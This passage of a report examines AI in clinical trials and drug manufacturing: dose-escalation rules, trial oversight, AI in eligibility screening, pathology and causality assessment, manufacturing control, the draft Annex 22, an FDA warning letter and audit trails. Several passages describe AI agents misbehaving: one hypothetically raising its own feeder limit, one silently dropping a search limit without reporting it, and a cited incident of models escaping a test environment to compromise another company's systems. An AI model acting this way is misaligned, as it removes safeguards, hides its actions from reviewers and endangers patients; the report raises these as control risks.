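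In cancer trials, companies often look for the highest dose that patients can tolerate, accepting some severe side effects because the disease is dangerous. The EMA considers this approach inappropriate for healthy volunteers. Many of these cancer trials use a statistical rule to recommend the next dose, and a committee decides whether to follow it.

A common choice is the Bayesian optimal interval design, or BOIN. Before the trial, the team defines a dose-limiting toxicity, meaning a side effect serious enough to count against the dose, and chooses the toxicity rate it will accept. Suppose the target is 30%. After each small group of patients, staff divide the number with a dose-limiting toxicity by the number treated at that dose:

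- If the result is 23.6% or less, the team raises the dose for the next group.
- If it is 35.8% or more, the team lowers the dose.
- Otherwise, the next group gets the same dose.

The thresholds come from comparing three possible true rates: 30%, a rate that is clearly too low and one that is clearly too high. By default the low rate is 60% of the target (18%) and the high rate is 140% of it (42%). The threshold for raising the dose is the observed rate that fits 18% and 30% equally well:

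ln(0.82 / 0.70) / ln[(0.30 × 0.82) / (0.18 × 0.70)] = 0.236

The same calculation with 30% and 42% gives 0.358. Anyone can work out the recommendations before the trial starts, so the committee knows what the algorithm will recommend for any count.

| Patients with toxicity | Observed rate | BOIN's recommendation | Facts that could justify overriding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 6 | 16.7% | Raise the dose | The patient died or lost an organ's function; several others had milder signs of the same damage; the drug already blocks its target fully |
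| 2 of 6 | 33.3% | Keep the dose | Both patients had the same irreversible heart damage, so the committee lowers the dose or stops |
| 3 of 6 | 50.0% | Lower the dose | An independent review finds that one event came from an infection that began before treatment, so the correct count is 2 of 6 |

A committee is needed partly because six patients provide so little information. If a dose causes severe toxicity in half of all patients, there is an 11% chance that no more than one of the first six will be affected, and BOIN will then recommend a higher dose. BOIN also has a safety rule that permanently excludes a dose once there is strong evidence that it is too toxic. With a target toxicity rate of 30%, the rule excludes a dose if at least four of the first six patients have severe toxicity.

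Timing is another reason, because the trial team usually counts toxicities over a fixed period, often the first three or four weeks. Fialuridine was an antiviral drug tested in the early 1990s. According to Attarwala, an initial examination of 43 patients treated for two or four weeks showed no liver damage. In the next trial, a patient suddenly developed liver failure in the 13th week. The investigators stopped the drug, but seven other patients later became severely ill and five of them died. A rule based on four weeks of data would have recommended higher doses.

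The committee also decides what the algorithm counts. If a patient with liver cancer has abnormal liver tests, a physician has to judge whether the drug or the cancer caused them, and that judgement can change the dose for the next group.

It should be easier for committees to override BOIN to be more cautious than to take more risk. A physician worried about a patient should be able to delay the next dose on the same day. To raise the dose when BOIN recommends lowering it, the committee should need a reason allowed by the protocol and agreement from someone who doesn't work for the sponsor. Otherwise, people who have spent years on a drug may find an innocent explanation for each toxicity.

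### Who can stop a trial

ICH E6(R3), the 2025 version of the international standard for good clinical practice, divides responsibility for participants among several parties. The investigator, who leads the trial at a hospital or clinic, reports serious adverse events to the sponsor immediately. A qualified physician at the site must be responsible for medical decisions about participants. The sponsor evaluates safety across all sites, informs regulators of unexpected serious reactions, and remains responsible for any of this work it contracts out.

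An ethics committee reviews the trial before it starts and then at intervals that depend on the risk. For larger or riskier trials, the sponsor may also set up an independent data monitoring committee to examine the results as they accumulate. This committee can often see which treatment each group received, information that the sponsor's own team should not see.

| Who | What they can stop |
|---|---|
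| Participant | Their own participation, at any time and without giving a reason |
| Investigator | A participant's treatment, or the trial at their own site |
| Sponsor | The whole trial |
| Ethics committee | The trial at the sites it oversees, by withdrawing its approval |
| Data monitoring committee | Nothing directly; it recommends that the sponsor continue, change or stop the trial |
| Regulator | The trial in its own country |

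The data monitoring committee usually has the best view of the evidence but can only advise the sponsor. The sponsor can reject that advice, but would have to defend its decision if participants were harmed. Early trials often have only a safety review group that includes the sponsor's own staff, so the written conclusions the EMA asks for are especially useful in those trials.

None of these parties can hand its duties to an AI system, but AI could still undermine the division of work between them. If the sponsor's staff use an agent that can read the unblinded results, one of its summaries could inadvertently reveal which treatment is doing better. Staff who know that may treat participants or interpret their symptoms differently. The data monitoring committee would need its own copy of the agent, with no connection to the sponsor's.

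In *VITAL*, Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026) propose a way to judge such systems before a trial. They work mainly for AstraZeneca, the chip company Nvidia and the research contractor IQVIA. Their framework rates an agent's risk by how autonomous it is, how reversible its actions are, how easily people can trace them, and how much they could harm patients. The rating covers everything the agent could plausibly do if its controls failed. If an agent is meant only to draft a dosing schedule, but its login also lets it change the schedule, the company should treat it as an agent that can change doses.

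The framework also treats human review as a control that the company has to test, and a company can't call a system low-risk just because it has a human reviewer. Rating autonomy separately would fill a gap in the FDA's draft, which has no scale for it.

### Choosing the participants

Trial staff spend a lot of time searching medical records for people who meet a trial's criteria. A language model can read doctors' notes, test results and medication lists, and suggest likely candidates.

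*Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* (Wójcik, Rulkiewicz and Domienik-Karłowicz, 2026) rates the evidence for different uses of AI in running trials on a scale from 0 to 8. Matching patients to trials and checking their eligibility had the strongest evidence, but it was only "moderate" because researchers had tested these tools mostly on old records or in simulated screening. No use scored above 6. The authors devised the scale themselves and haven't validated it, but their main finding, that no use reached the top band, held under every weighting they tried.

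Wrongly selecting a patient for a trial is easier to correct than missing one who qualifies. Suppose a hospital has 5,000 patients with kidney disease, and 100 of them qualify for the kidney tablet's trial. A model that finds 90% of those who qualify and wrongly selects 2% of the others will produce a list of 188 people. Staff can read 188 records carefully and remove the 98 people who don't qualify, but nobody will look at the ten eligible patients the model missed. If the model tends to miss people with short or badly translated records, the trial will provide less evidence about how the drug works in patients like them.

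A patient enrolled by mistake can be injured, for example because they take a medicine that slows the breakdown of the new drug or have a heart condition recorded only in a scanned letter. The model can suggest candidates without anyone's approval, but an investigator should confirm each person's eligibility from the original records before the first dose. A model that decides whether participants stay under observation or go home, like the one in the FDA's example of a drug with life-threatening reactions, needs the same independent check.

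Writing eligibility criteria is a different task from applying them. Burugupalli and colleagues cite an evaluation in which trial designs written by language models agreed with the comparison designs much less on eligibility criteria and outcome measures than on recruitment and treatment plans. Physicians and statisticians should write the eligibility criteria and outcome measures, because these determine who bears the risk of a trial and what everyone learns from it.

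### Reading biopsies

Many trials depend on someone's interpretation of an image. In trials for MASH, a severe form of fatty liver disease, pathologists examine liver biopsies and score the fat, inflammation and scarring. Several experts usually score each biopsy independently, which is slow, and their scores vary.

In December 2025 the FDA qualified AIM-NASH for this work. The program analyses images of a biopsy and proposes a score for each feature. The pathologist reviews the whole slide and the program's output, accepts or rejects the scores, and is fully responsible for the final reading (FDA (2025)). The EMA had qualified the program more than nine months earlier. Its *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) covers using the program both to select patients and to measure a trial's results.

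In the validation studies, readings made with AIM-NASH agreed with an expert consensus about as well as readings by individual pathologists, the current standard. The tool's main benefits would therefore be saving time and scoring more consistently from one slide to the next.

Because a program is consistent, it may repeat a mistake on every similar slide, whereas unrelated mistakes by several pathologists partly cancel out. A placebo group helps because the same mistake in both groups usually makes a drug's effect harder to see rather than creating a false one. But if a drug changes how tissue looks without healing it, the program might score the treated patients as improved, and regulators could approve a drug that doesn't work.

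A pathologist who sees the proposed score first may also choose a score close to it, as Sanofi's committee members might with their agent's assessment. In the kidney programme, the sponsor could ask pathologists to score one biopsy in five before seeing the program's result, without knowing which patients took the drug. The sponsor would then learn, before the results reached a regulator, whether the program and the unaided pathologists disagreed more often in one treatment group than in the other.

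### Did the drug cause it?

When a participant has a heart attack, someone has to judge whether the drug could have caused it. That judgement helps determine how fast the company must report the event, and in an early trial it can stop dosing. In a large trial with a placebo group, each judgement matters less because statisticians can compare the number of heart attacks in each group. A trial with six people at each dose is usually too small for that comparison.

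CIOMS's *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025) describes a drug company's AI model for this task. CIOMS, the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences, brings together regulators, companies and academics to write guidance on drug safety. The model takes into account, for example, whether the timing fits, whether the event is a known side effect, and whether it returned when the patient took the drug again. Its developers trained it on 50,000 cases that medical experts had assessed and tested it on 20,000 others.

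For comparison, Naranjo and colleagues (1981), in *A method for estimating the probability of adverse drug reactions*, asked two physicians and four pharmacists to assess 63 suspected reactions. The assessors first classified each case as "definite", "probable", "possible" or "doubtful" using only the definitions of those terms. Weeks later they reassessed the cases by answering a fixed set of questions and adding up a score.

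| Who assessed the events | Result |
|---|---|
| AI model, compared with the company's experts | Flagged 90% of the events that experts had linked to the drug; experts agreed with 78% of its flags |
| Six assessors using definitions only | Agreed on 38% to 63% of cases, depending on the pair (kappa 0.21 to 0.40) |
| The same assessors using fixed questions | Agreed on 83% to 92% of cases (kappa 0.69 to 0.86) |

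These results don't show that the AI is better than people. The model chose between two answers while the assessors chose among four, and agreement is harder with more options. The answers counted as correct also came from the company's experts, so the model's accuracy measures how often it agreed with them. If the experts made consistent errors, the model would have learned those errors.

For every 1,000 events that the experts linked to the drug, the model would miss 100 and wrongly flag about 257 others. A physician can review the false alarms, but the missed events are dangerous because a company that used the model to decide which cases a physician sees might never look at them again.

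The developers tested the model only on reports about drugs already on the market, where they considered the risk lower. CIOMS lists clinical trial cases as high-risk. A new drug has no established list of side effects, so the model would lack one of its most useful clues, and a trial sponsor shouldn't rely on the published accuracy. The older study suggests that having physicians answer the same questions about every event would be a simpler improvement. AI could collect the dates, doses and test results for them.

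CIOMS advises more broadly that the amount of human oversight should depend on the harm an undetected mistake could cause. As a rule, some oversight is necessary, and a company that leaves people out of any major or supporting safety process should justify this with a risk assessment. Staff should feel free to challenge the AI's output but also consider that an unexpected result may be right. After a change to the system, they should focus their checks on the kinds of case it affects. Like the EMA, CIOMS urges particular care with generative AI.

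This is good advice, although CIOMS sets no minimum amount of checking. One of its examples shows how a company might reduce oversight gradually. An AI assistant translates side-effect reports, and human translators check every translation. The translators now correct fewer than 10% of the translations, so the team is considering checking only a sample. That seems reasonable for routine reports, but when a report describes a death in a trial, a second person should still read the original.

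### Letting software stop the next dose

The best argument for more automation is that people are slow to notice harm and sometimes slow to act on it. In the TGN1412 trial, an outside laboratory analysed the blood samples taken eight hours after the infusions, and Suntharalingam and colleagues report that the doctors did not have the results while the men's condition worsened. In the French trial, nobody stopped the next morning's doses. Software that monitored heart rates, laboratory results and hospital admissions could alert a physician at any hour.

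The system could also do more than send an alert. The EMA wants stopping rules to be unambiguous and to stop dosing immediately, so a computer could enforce many of them. If a volunteer in the kidney trial went to hospital, the system could lock the tablets for the rest of the group until an investigator had examined the evidence and unlocked them. In the French trial, a lock like this would have forced someone to make a decision before the morning dose.

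An automatic lock and a human-led restart make sense because an unnecessary dose can kill someone, whereas an unnecessary pause delays the company by a day. In this report's terms, a person is on the loop for the pause in dosing and leads the decision to resume.

False alarms limit how much a sponsor can rely on automatic pauses. If 40 volunteers wear heart monitors for ten days and the software checks each of them every hour, it will make 9,600 checks. If one check in a thousand produces a false alarm, the trial will stop about ten times for no reason, and staff may begin to unlock the tablets without checking what caused the alarm. The sponsor should reserve automatic pauses for a few clear events, such as a hospital admission or a drug level above the limit, and send weaker signals to a physician as alerts.

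Automatic pauses are also better suited to trials in healthy volunteers, who lose nothing by missing a tablet, than to trials in patients with advanced cancer, who may lose a treatment that is working. Stopping some drugs suddenly is also dangerous in itself. Where a pause could harm patients in these ways, the software could block new patients and higher doses, but a physician should decide whether a patient already on treatment continues.

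AI that helps safety staff search for patterns could also reveal harm sooner, if it searches correctly. CIOMS describes tests in which GPT-4 turned plain-language questions into database searches, so that safety scientists didn't have to wait for programmers. GPT-4 passed 8.3% of the tests when given only the structure of the database, and 78.3% when given a document explaining the business context. A search that fails with an error message is harmless, but if a search leaves out half of the liver injuries without warning, a scientist could conclude that the drug is safe. Until the results are much better, someone who knows the database should check any search that a safety decision depends on.

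There is little direct evidence that AI finds harm earlier in live trials. A sponsor could gather such evidence by running AI software alongside its normal safety monitoring. An independent physician would receive the alerts and could intervene if someone was in danger, while the trial staff worked as usual. Afterwards, the sponsor could work out how many real problems the software had found first, how many hours earlier it had found them, and how many alerts had been false.

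## Manufacturing control and batch release

For decades, drug factories have let software adjust production without human approval. They can do this safely because people set limits on the adjustments in advance, and a person or department must release each batch before it leaves the factory. AI models can predict more about a product than older control software, but factories must also detect when those predictions are wrong. Regulators accept such models for many tasks. In 2025 European regulators proposed keeping generative AI out of critical manufacturing work, but they are now reconsidering that proposal.

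### Control within approved limits

Suppose the kidney drug reaches the market as a 500 mg tablet with 100 mg of drug in it, so the powder that goes into the tablet press should be 20% drug. One feeder supplies the drug and another supplies the inactive ingredients, at a combined 10 kg an hour. Drug content is a quality attribute, a measurable property that the tablets must have, and software could control it like this:

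1. A sensor shines near-infrared light on the moving powder and records how much comes back at each wavelength.
2. A model trained on powders of known composition converts the reading into a drug content. Here it predicts 19.4%.
3. The controller compares the prediction with the 20% target. It raises the drug feeder from 2.00 to 2.06 kg an hour and slows the other feeder to keep the total constant.
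4. If a correction would take the drug feeder outside its approved range of 1.90 to 2.10 kg an hour, the controller stops the line and alerts an operator.

IFPMA's *Artificial intelligence in pharmaceutical manufacturing* (2026), a position paper from the drug industry's international federation, describes larger models called digital twins, which represent a production step or a whole process. A digital twin might predict the yield of an antibody, for example. A company can use it to control the process or only to schedule production runs, and IFPMA notes that the risk differs between these uses. Errors in process control are more serious because they change the medicine rather than just waste time.

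Step 3 is acceptable without a human decision because of the approved range. Before selling the tablet, the company ran experiments and trial batches to show that every feeder setting in the range produces good tablets. ICH Q8, the international guideline on pharmaceutical development, calls a proven combination of such ranges a design space. Moving within it doesn't count as a process change, but moving outside it normally requires a regulator's approval. Having an operator approve each small correction would add delay but no new evidence, and the factory can still discard bad powder.

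The range also limits the damage when the model is wrong. Suppose a new supplier's filler reflects light differently, which makes the model's predictions two percentage points too low. The powder is correct at 20%, but the model predicts 18%, so the controller adds more drug. Without the limit, it would continue until the tablets contained about 110 mg. With the limit, it stops at 2.10 kg an hour, when they contain about 105 mg. A limit on the predicted drug content would not prevent this error, because the prediction would move closer to 20% as the tablets got stronger.

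The software should therefore never widen its own range. An AI agent told to keep the line running might respond to repeated stops by raising the feeder limit to 2.25, which would remove the protection just when the model was failing. Production and quality staff should find out why the line keeps stopping and test some tablets. If the range is too narrow, they can propose a new one with supporting evidence.

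IFPMA suggests a faster route for updating models, in which regulators agree beforehand on the performance an updated algorithm must reach. This seems reasonable, as long as someone other than the update's developers runs the tests.

### Who releases the batch

In the European Union, the Qualified Person certifies that the manufacturer has made and checked each batch according to the law and the medicine's marketing authorisation. The Qualified Person can rely on work by laboratory staff and contractors under a proper quality system, but remains responsible for the certification. US rules give the job to a department, the quality unit, instead of a named individual. The unit has the authority to approve or reject each batch and must review the production records first. Neither system lets a company assign this responsibility to software.

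Traditionally, a laboratory tests a small sample of finished tablets before release. In real-time release testing, the company instead uses measurements from the production process, with the regulator's approval. ICH's guidance treats both kinds of result the same way, and someone still has to review them with the manufacturing records before the batch goes on sale.

For the kidney tablet, the Qualified Person would no longer wait for a laboratory to measure drug content. She would have to decide whether to trust the near-infrared readings. To do so, she would need to know whether the line stayed within its limits, whether the factory discarded the powder from the periods when it didn't, whether anyone had altered the model since its last test, and whether the ingredients resembled those in the training data. The last question matters most with the new filler, because a model with a consistent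 error can still produce a smooth, reassuring chart.

The person reviewing a batch can't read tens of thousands of measurements, so she relies on software to pick out the unusual ones and on the rules that define "unusual". The quality department should approve those rules, and she should sometimes examine an hour of production in which the software flagged nothing.

ICH also says that a company shouldn't use a passing laboratory test to release a batch that has failed real-time testing. Although laboratory tests are often more precise, a small sample may contain none of the faulty tablets, just as it may miss underfilled vials scattered through a batch.

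Laboratory tests remain useful for checking the model. In the FDA's example of a camera that checks how full vials are, a separate measurement of some vials kept the AI's influence low. A company that drops its laboratory test loses that independent evidence. It could still send samples to the laboratory every week, which would reveal within days that the new filler was causing errors in the model's results.

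### The draft Annex 22

The EU and PIC/S, an international network of medicines inspectorates, jointly published a draft annex on AI to the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP) on 7 July 2025 and took comments until 7 October, according to NSF's *Revised EU- PIC/S GMP on Documentation, Computer Systems and AI* (2025). The draft, PIC/S's *Annex 22*, covers models used in "critical" applications, which directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity.

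The draft allows only static, deterministic models in critical applications. A static model doesn't change as it encounters new data, and a deterministic one always gives the same output for the same input. The tablet controller could qualify even though it adjusts the feeder all day, because the model that analyzes the light stays the same. If the model retrained itself each night on the day's readings, it would be dynamic, and under the draft manufacturers should not use it. The draft also excludes generative AI and large language models from critical applications, but manufacturers may use them for non-critical work if a qualified person takes responsibility for checking that the output is suitable.

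A permitted model must pass a test the company plans in advance. An expert in the process describes what the model is for, including rare situations that may arise, and sets the pass mark. The pass mark must be at least as high as the performance of the process the model replaces, so the company has to know how well the old process works.

Under the draft, test data must cover every relevant subgroup, with enough examples in each to give a reliable result. The company should verify the correct answers, for instance by having several experts label the data independently, and it can't reuse data from the model's development. Staff who have seen the test data shouldn't train the model, although in a small organisation they may do so alongside a colleague who hasn't seen the data. The company must also record each use of the test data. Otherwise, developers could adjust a model after every failed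 attempt until it passed, and the result would be a poor guide to how it performs on new cases.

During testing, the system should log the model's confidence in each answer where possible. Under the draft, companies should set a suitable threshold, for which it gives no figure, and consider having the model return "undecided" when its confidence is very low. A high score does not guarantee a correct answer, since a model can produce one for an input unlike anything in its training data. Under the draft, companies should therefore also monitor whether the inputs are drifting away from those they tested.

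A company must still test a model when a human reviews its output. If it tests the model less thoroughly because an operator makes the final decision, it must keep records of the reviews and monitor the operator's training and consistency as it would for any other manual process. It may also have to check every output.

The annex is not yet in force. In February, EMA (2026) expected to publish the final version by the end of the year, but EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) of a June meeting put publication in early 2027. The rules on generative AI could change before then.

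### Visual inspection

The requirement to match the old process is easiest to apply where companies already measure how well people do the work. Inspecting injectable medicines is the best example. A vial may contain a glass fragment or have a hairline crack that lets in bacteria, so EU rules require manufacturers to inspect every filled container. In a standard manual method, an inspector gently swirls the vial and looks at it for about five seconds against a white background and five against a black one.

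Human inspectors miss many small particles in vials. The United States Pharmacopeia, which publishes quality standards for medicines, reports that inspectors find a single 150-micrometre particle in a clear vial about 70% of the time, a 100-micrometre particle about 40% of the time, and a 50-micrometre particle almost never.

Companies often compare inspectors with machines using a method from *Generalized Methodology for Evaluation of Parenteral Inspection Procedures* (Knapp and Kushner, 1980). It works as follows:

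1. Staff assemble a set of good and defective vials, perhaps 250 in all.
2. Several inspectors examine the whole set repeatedly under normal working conditions, for example until each vial has had 50 inspections.
3. Staff calculate how often the inspectors rejected each vial. Those rejected at least 70% of the time form the "reject zone".
4. The average rejection rate for the vials in this zone is the human benchmark.
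5. The machine inspects the same vials several times, and its average for the reject zone must at least equal the benchmark.

Here is an invented example with only three vials in the reject zone:

| Defect | Rejected by inspectors | Rejected by the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Cracked neck | 48 of 50 (96%) | 10 of 10 (100%) |
| Dark fibre | 41 of 50 (82%) | 10 of 10 (100%) |
| Glass fragment | 36 of 50 (72%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
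| **Average** | **83%** | **87%** |

The machine passes on average but does worse on glass, possibly the most dangerous of the three. The Annex 22 draft would help because it asks companies to consider subgroups, such as defect type and severity, and lets them set a different pass mark for each. Ten runs are also too few to judge the machine on glass. With 6 rejections out of 10, its true rejection rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. A deterministic model can still give different answers about the same vial, because each run uses a new image and the fragment moves between images.

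More fundamentally, the method relies on inspectors' own decisions to determine which vials count as defective. A vial with a fragment that people usually miss never enters the reject zone, so the method doesn't measure whether a machine can find it. Companies should add vials with defects that they have planted and confirmed by other means. They should also check which part of each image influenced the model, as the draft recommends. A model that rejects cracked vials because they all have one supplier's distinctive cap will pass a cracked vial with an ordinary cap.

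Passing the comparison doesn't settle how strict the machine should be. Suppose a batch of 100,000 vials includes 500 defective ones, and the company can choose between three settings:

| Setting | Defective vials missed | Good vials rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Strict: rejects 95% of defective and 5% of good vials | 25 | 4,975 |
| Middle: rejects 90% of defective and 1% of good vials | 50 | 995 |
| Lenient: rejects 80% of defective and 0.2% of good vials | 100 | 199 |

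The lenient setting fails, because inspectors in the example reject 83%. Choosing between the other two means deciding whether stopping 25 more defective vials is worth losing 3,980 good ones. It probably is for a common painkiller, but for a scarce cancer drug, the lost vials could mean missed treatments. Quality staff and physicians should make that choice, and the machine can then apply it without approval for each vial.

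Sending every rejected vial to an inspector to avoid the waste could undo the benefit of the strict setting. Under that setting, the inspector would receive 475 defective vials among the rejects. If she detects 83% of them, she will return about 80 to the batch. Together with the 25 that the machine missed, roughly 105 defective vials would reach patients, more than under the lenient setting with no second inspection. The company would do better to discard the clear rejects and give inspectors only the vials that the model marks as undecided.

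A better model can reduce both kinds of error. IFPMA reports that older inspection software often rejects large numbers of good vials and that deep learning (neural networks with many layers) can lower that number, but IFPMA gives no detection rates. Under the EU's rules for sterile medicines, staff should test the machine with known defects before each start and regularly during the batch, whichever software the company uses. These tests would reveal a failing lamp or a dirty lens before the whole batch had gone through.

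### The Purolea warning letter

On 2 April 2026 the FDA sent a warning letter to a small manufacturer of homeopathic drugs in Michigan. DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) describes this as the first time the agency had cited a drug manufacturer for relying improperly on AI to meet its manufacturing obligations. NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026) counts it as the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI. The earlier letters concerned whether an AI system was itself a medical device, according to Morgan Lewis' *FDA’s Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026).

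The letter, the FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), followed an inspection in October 2025. The company had used AI agents to write its product specifications, its procedures and the master records that tell staff how to make each batch. The FDA found that the company had failed to review these documents for accuracy and compliance, as US rules require its quality unit to do. The company had also distributed drugs without first validating its process, which means showing that the process can reliably make a good product. When the inspectors pointed this out, the company replied that it hadn't known about the requirement because the AI agent had never mentioned it.

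AI was only part of the problem. The inspectors also found insects and filth in the factory, and the company had released drugs without testing them for microbes or reviewing the batch records. A company this careless might have written equally poor procedures by hand, so the case can't show how often AI causes problems at well-run manufacturers.

In its letter, the FDA wrote that if the company resumed production, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendation from an AI agent used for manufacturing compliance. This requirement puts a human in the loop for procedures and specifications. The agency didn't forbid the company to use AI.

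A reviewer who only checked the documents for mistakes might have overlooked the missing validation, because every sentence in them could have been correct. She would have needed to know the requirement already or to compare the documents with a list of the legal requirements. A company that uses AI because nobody on its staff knows the rules can't provide that review. The FDA recommended that this company hire a qualified consultant if it started making drugs again.

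### Should generative AI stay out of critical work?

Industry groups object to much of Annex 22. The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE, 2025) gives the most detailed comments. It wants manufacturers to be allowed to use generative and continuously learning models in critical applications after rigorous evaluation, and argues that a ban would hold back innovation.

It also objects to dividing all applications into critical and non-critical ones, because risk comes in degrees, and it notes that the draft never defines "direct impact". In the Michigan case, for example, an AI-written specification doesn't touch the product, but staff use it to decide which batches pass. A European inspector could reasonably call that critical and forbid it, while the FDA would allow it with review. ISPE is right to recommend a graduated approach like the FDA's.

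ISPE proposes automated monitoring that alerts experts when a result looks abnormal, as an alternative to checking every output. This can work for the tablet line, where a drug content of 26% would stand out. It is less convincing for language models, because a false sentence in a batch summary can look exactly like a true one, so the monitor may miss it.

The clearest explanation of the regulators' reasons is a talk by Ib Alstrup, a Danish inspector who leads the drafting of the annex. McGhee (2026) summarises the talk in *Innovation and Regulation*, though the Danish agency hasn't vetted her account. Alstrup was concerned that language models produce false information in confident wording and tend to give an answer when they should indicate uncertainty. Human review might not solve this, because people become less vigilant when the output is usually right. He described three options: keeping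 the ban, allowing language models with human oversight, or allowing them with technical controls known as guardrails.

Even without a ban, a language model would struggle to pass the draft's tests. Drapeau (2026) points out in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* that companies don't know what text these models learned from, so they can't easily prove that the test data are new to the model. Companies could solve this by collecting test data after training has finished, which the draft allows. His other objections are harder to answer. A model's explanation may be a justification it produces after giving its answer, and its probabilities don't measure whether a statement is true.

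EMA may still relax the rule. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs its manufacturing inspectors' group, says in Cell & Gene's *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (2026) that the drafters are considering whether to judge a model by its effect on patients and products instead of its type. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, the page for a workshop that opened on 30 June 2026, lists the agency's questions for experts, including whether some critical decisions are unsuitable for generative AI whatever the guardrails and oversight. EMA also asked for proof that guardrails work. It had invited academics, but its *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) shows representatives of industry associations leading all six topics. Their practical experience is useful, but the associations' members want the rule relaxed, so EMA should also seek independent tests.

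Continuously learning models are the easier case. If an inspection model learns from the inspectors' decisions, and the inspectors begin to pass doubtful vials because the factory is behind schedule, the model will learn to pass them too, and its original test results will no longer apply. The company can get most of the benefit of continuous learning by collecting new images during production, training a new version separately, and testing that version on vials that weren't in its training data before it replaces the old one. The draft already permits this because each version in use would be static.

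The best test for whether to allow a use of generative AI is whether someone would notice an error before it did harm. McGhee reports that the drafters are considering similar wording for uses where the impact is high and mistakes are hard to detect. If a language model drafts a cleaning procedure, an expert can compare each step with the factory's validated method, so there is no good reason to ban that use. But if the model searches 300 reports of production problems and selects five as relevant to a batch, the Qualified Person would certify the batch without seeing a sixth that it wrongly left out. Regulators should prohibit that use until a company has measured how many serious problems the model and its reviewer miss together.

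## Records, traceability and robustness tests

To find out how many problems a model and its reviewer both miss, a company has to record what the model produced and what the reviewer did with it. US and EU rules already require such records for regulated work. But regulators wrote those rules with human users of software in mind, and an AI agent can take dozens of steps between one human decision and the next. Records also cover only what has already happened, so to learn whether a model will work on the next compound or in the next factory, the company has to test it on cases unlike those it was trained on.

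### One complete record

Suppose the kidney programme's chemists ask an agent whether a compound called K-214 is likely to injure the liver. If the compound later does so, someone who wasn't involved should be able to work out what the team knew and why it acted as it did. This invented record would make that possible:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Can K-214 go straight into a rat study, or does it need a test on human liver cells first? |
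| Request | Chemist R. Osei, 9 November, 10:02 |
| Data source | Company liver-toxicity database, version of 1 November, 2,000 compounds |
| Versions | Agent 3.2; toxicity model 2.4; the language model's exact version number |
| Prompt | Full text, including the company's standing instructions to the agent |
| Tool calls | Retrieved the structure; ran the toxicity model; searched for tested compounds with a similarity of at least 0.40 and found none; searched again with no minimum and found one at 0.32 |
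| Output | 12% risk of liver injury; recommendation to go straight to the rat study |
| Confidence | 15% of compounds with predictions this low proved toxic in the last test; a separate program marked K-214 as outside the model's tested range |
| Reviewer | Toxicologist M. Lindqvist, 14:05 to 14:31; opened the structure, the prediction and both searches |
| Override and reason | Rejected the recommendation and ordered the liver-cell test, because the database has no close relative of K-214 |
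| Signature | M. Lindqvist, 14:31, "reviewed and rejected" |
| Later result | Added 24 November: K-214 damaged liver cells |

The entry for the two searches is the most revealing. The agent found no close relative of K-214, so it removed the similarity limit and continued, but its recommendation didn't mention this. If the company had kept only the prompt and the answer, nobody could have discovered what the agent had done.

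Burugupalli and colleagues want a log of such steps for every run. At a minimum, it would record the person or process that started the task, the agent's instructions, the sources it retrieved, its intermediate plans, and each tool call with its settings and result. It would also record errors, repeated attempts, any safety control that the run triggered, the versions used, the output, the human review and the actions that followed.

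The last row of K-214's record is easy to leave out because the result arrives two weeks later. Without that result, the company can't tell whether its toxicologists improve on the model when they overrule it. The company should also add later results for the recommendations the toxicologists accepted.

The agent must not be able to edit its own log. Burugupalli and colleagues recommend logs that reveal tampering, and security limits that hold even when a model doesn't follow its instructions. They cite an incident in which OpenAI's models exploited a previously unknown flaw in a proxy server during an internal test, reached the internet and compromised systems at another company, Hugging Face.

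### What the rules require

The main US rule is Part 11 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (21 CFR Part 11), which sets out when the FDA will accept electronic records and signatures in place of paper. The computer must keep an audit trail, which is a protected, time-stamped record of who created, changed or deleted data. A change must not hide the earlier entry. Each electronic signature must belong to one individual and show the signer's name, the time and what the signature means, such as review, approval or authorship.

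Part 11 covers records that other FDA rules require and electronic records that companies submit to the agency. K-214's record probably falls outside it as long as the prediction only guides the team's own choices. The company should still keep an audit trail in case it later cites the prediction in an application, because it can't create one afterwards. The FDA announced in 2003 that it would use discretion in enforcing some parts of the rule, including those on audit trails, but companies must still meet the record-keeping requirements in the agency's other rules.

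ProPharma's *Annex 11 2011 Version vs. Annex 11 2025 Draft Version* (2025) explains that Annex 11 to the European Union's GMP guide applies to all computerised systems used in GMP-regulated work. The version in force dates from 2011 and doesn't mention AI. It is more flexible than Part 11 about audit trails, because companies should consider whether a system needs one based on a risk assessment. But companies should also document the reason for any change to or deletion of GMP-relevant data, which Part 11 itself doesn't require. A computer system used for certifying batches should allow only a Qualified Person to certify them, with an electronic signature.

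Annex 11 is being revised. The 2025 draft, PIC/S's *Annex 11*, has separate sections on audit trails and on identity and access management. According to the European Commission, a companion draft on documentation would require records to stay complete and readable throughout their life, whether text, images, video or audio. Paris (2026) reports in *European GMP Regulations* that the drafting group was working through about 2,900 comments on Annex 11 in April. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) schedules delivery of the final text to the Commission for the last quarter of 2026.

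Under the ALCOA+ principles, regulators expect data to be attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original, accurate, complete, consistent, enduring and available. Niazi (2025) lists these principles in *Regulatory Perspectives for AI/ML Implementation in Pharmaceutical GMP Environments* and warns that opaque models can hide where data came from and make an audit harder.

### Whose signature does an agent's action carry?

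The rules on attribution are the hardest to apply to agents. Suppose a toxicologist asks an agent to correct 40 mislabelled test results overnight. If it works through her account, the audit trail will credit her with 40 corrections she didn't make. If it has its own account, the trail will be accurate, but the agent still can't sign for the corrections, because under Part 11 a signature belongs to an individual. She can't lend it her password to sign with either, because only the owner of a signature may use it.

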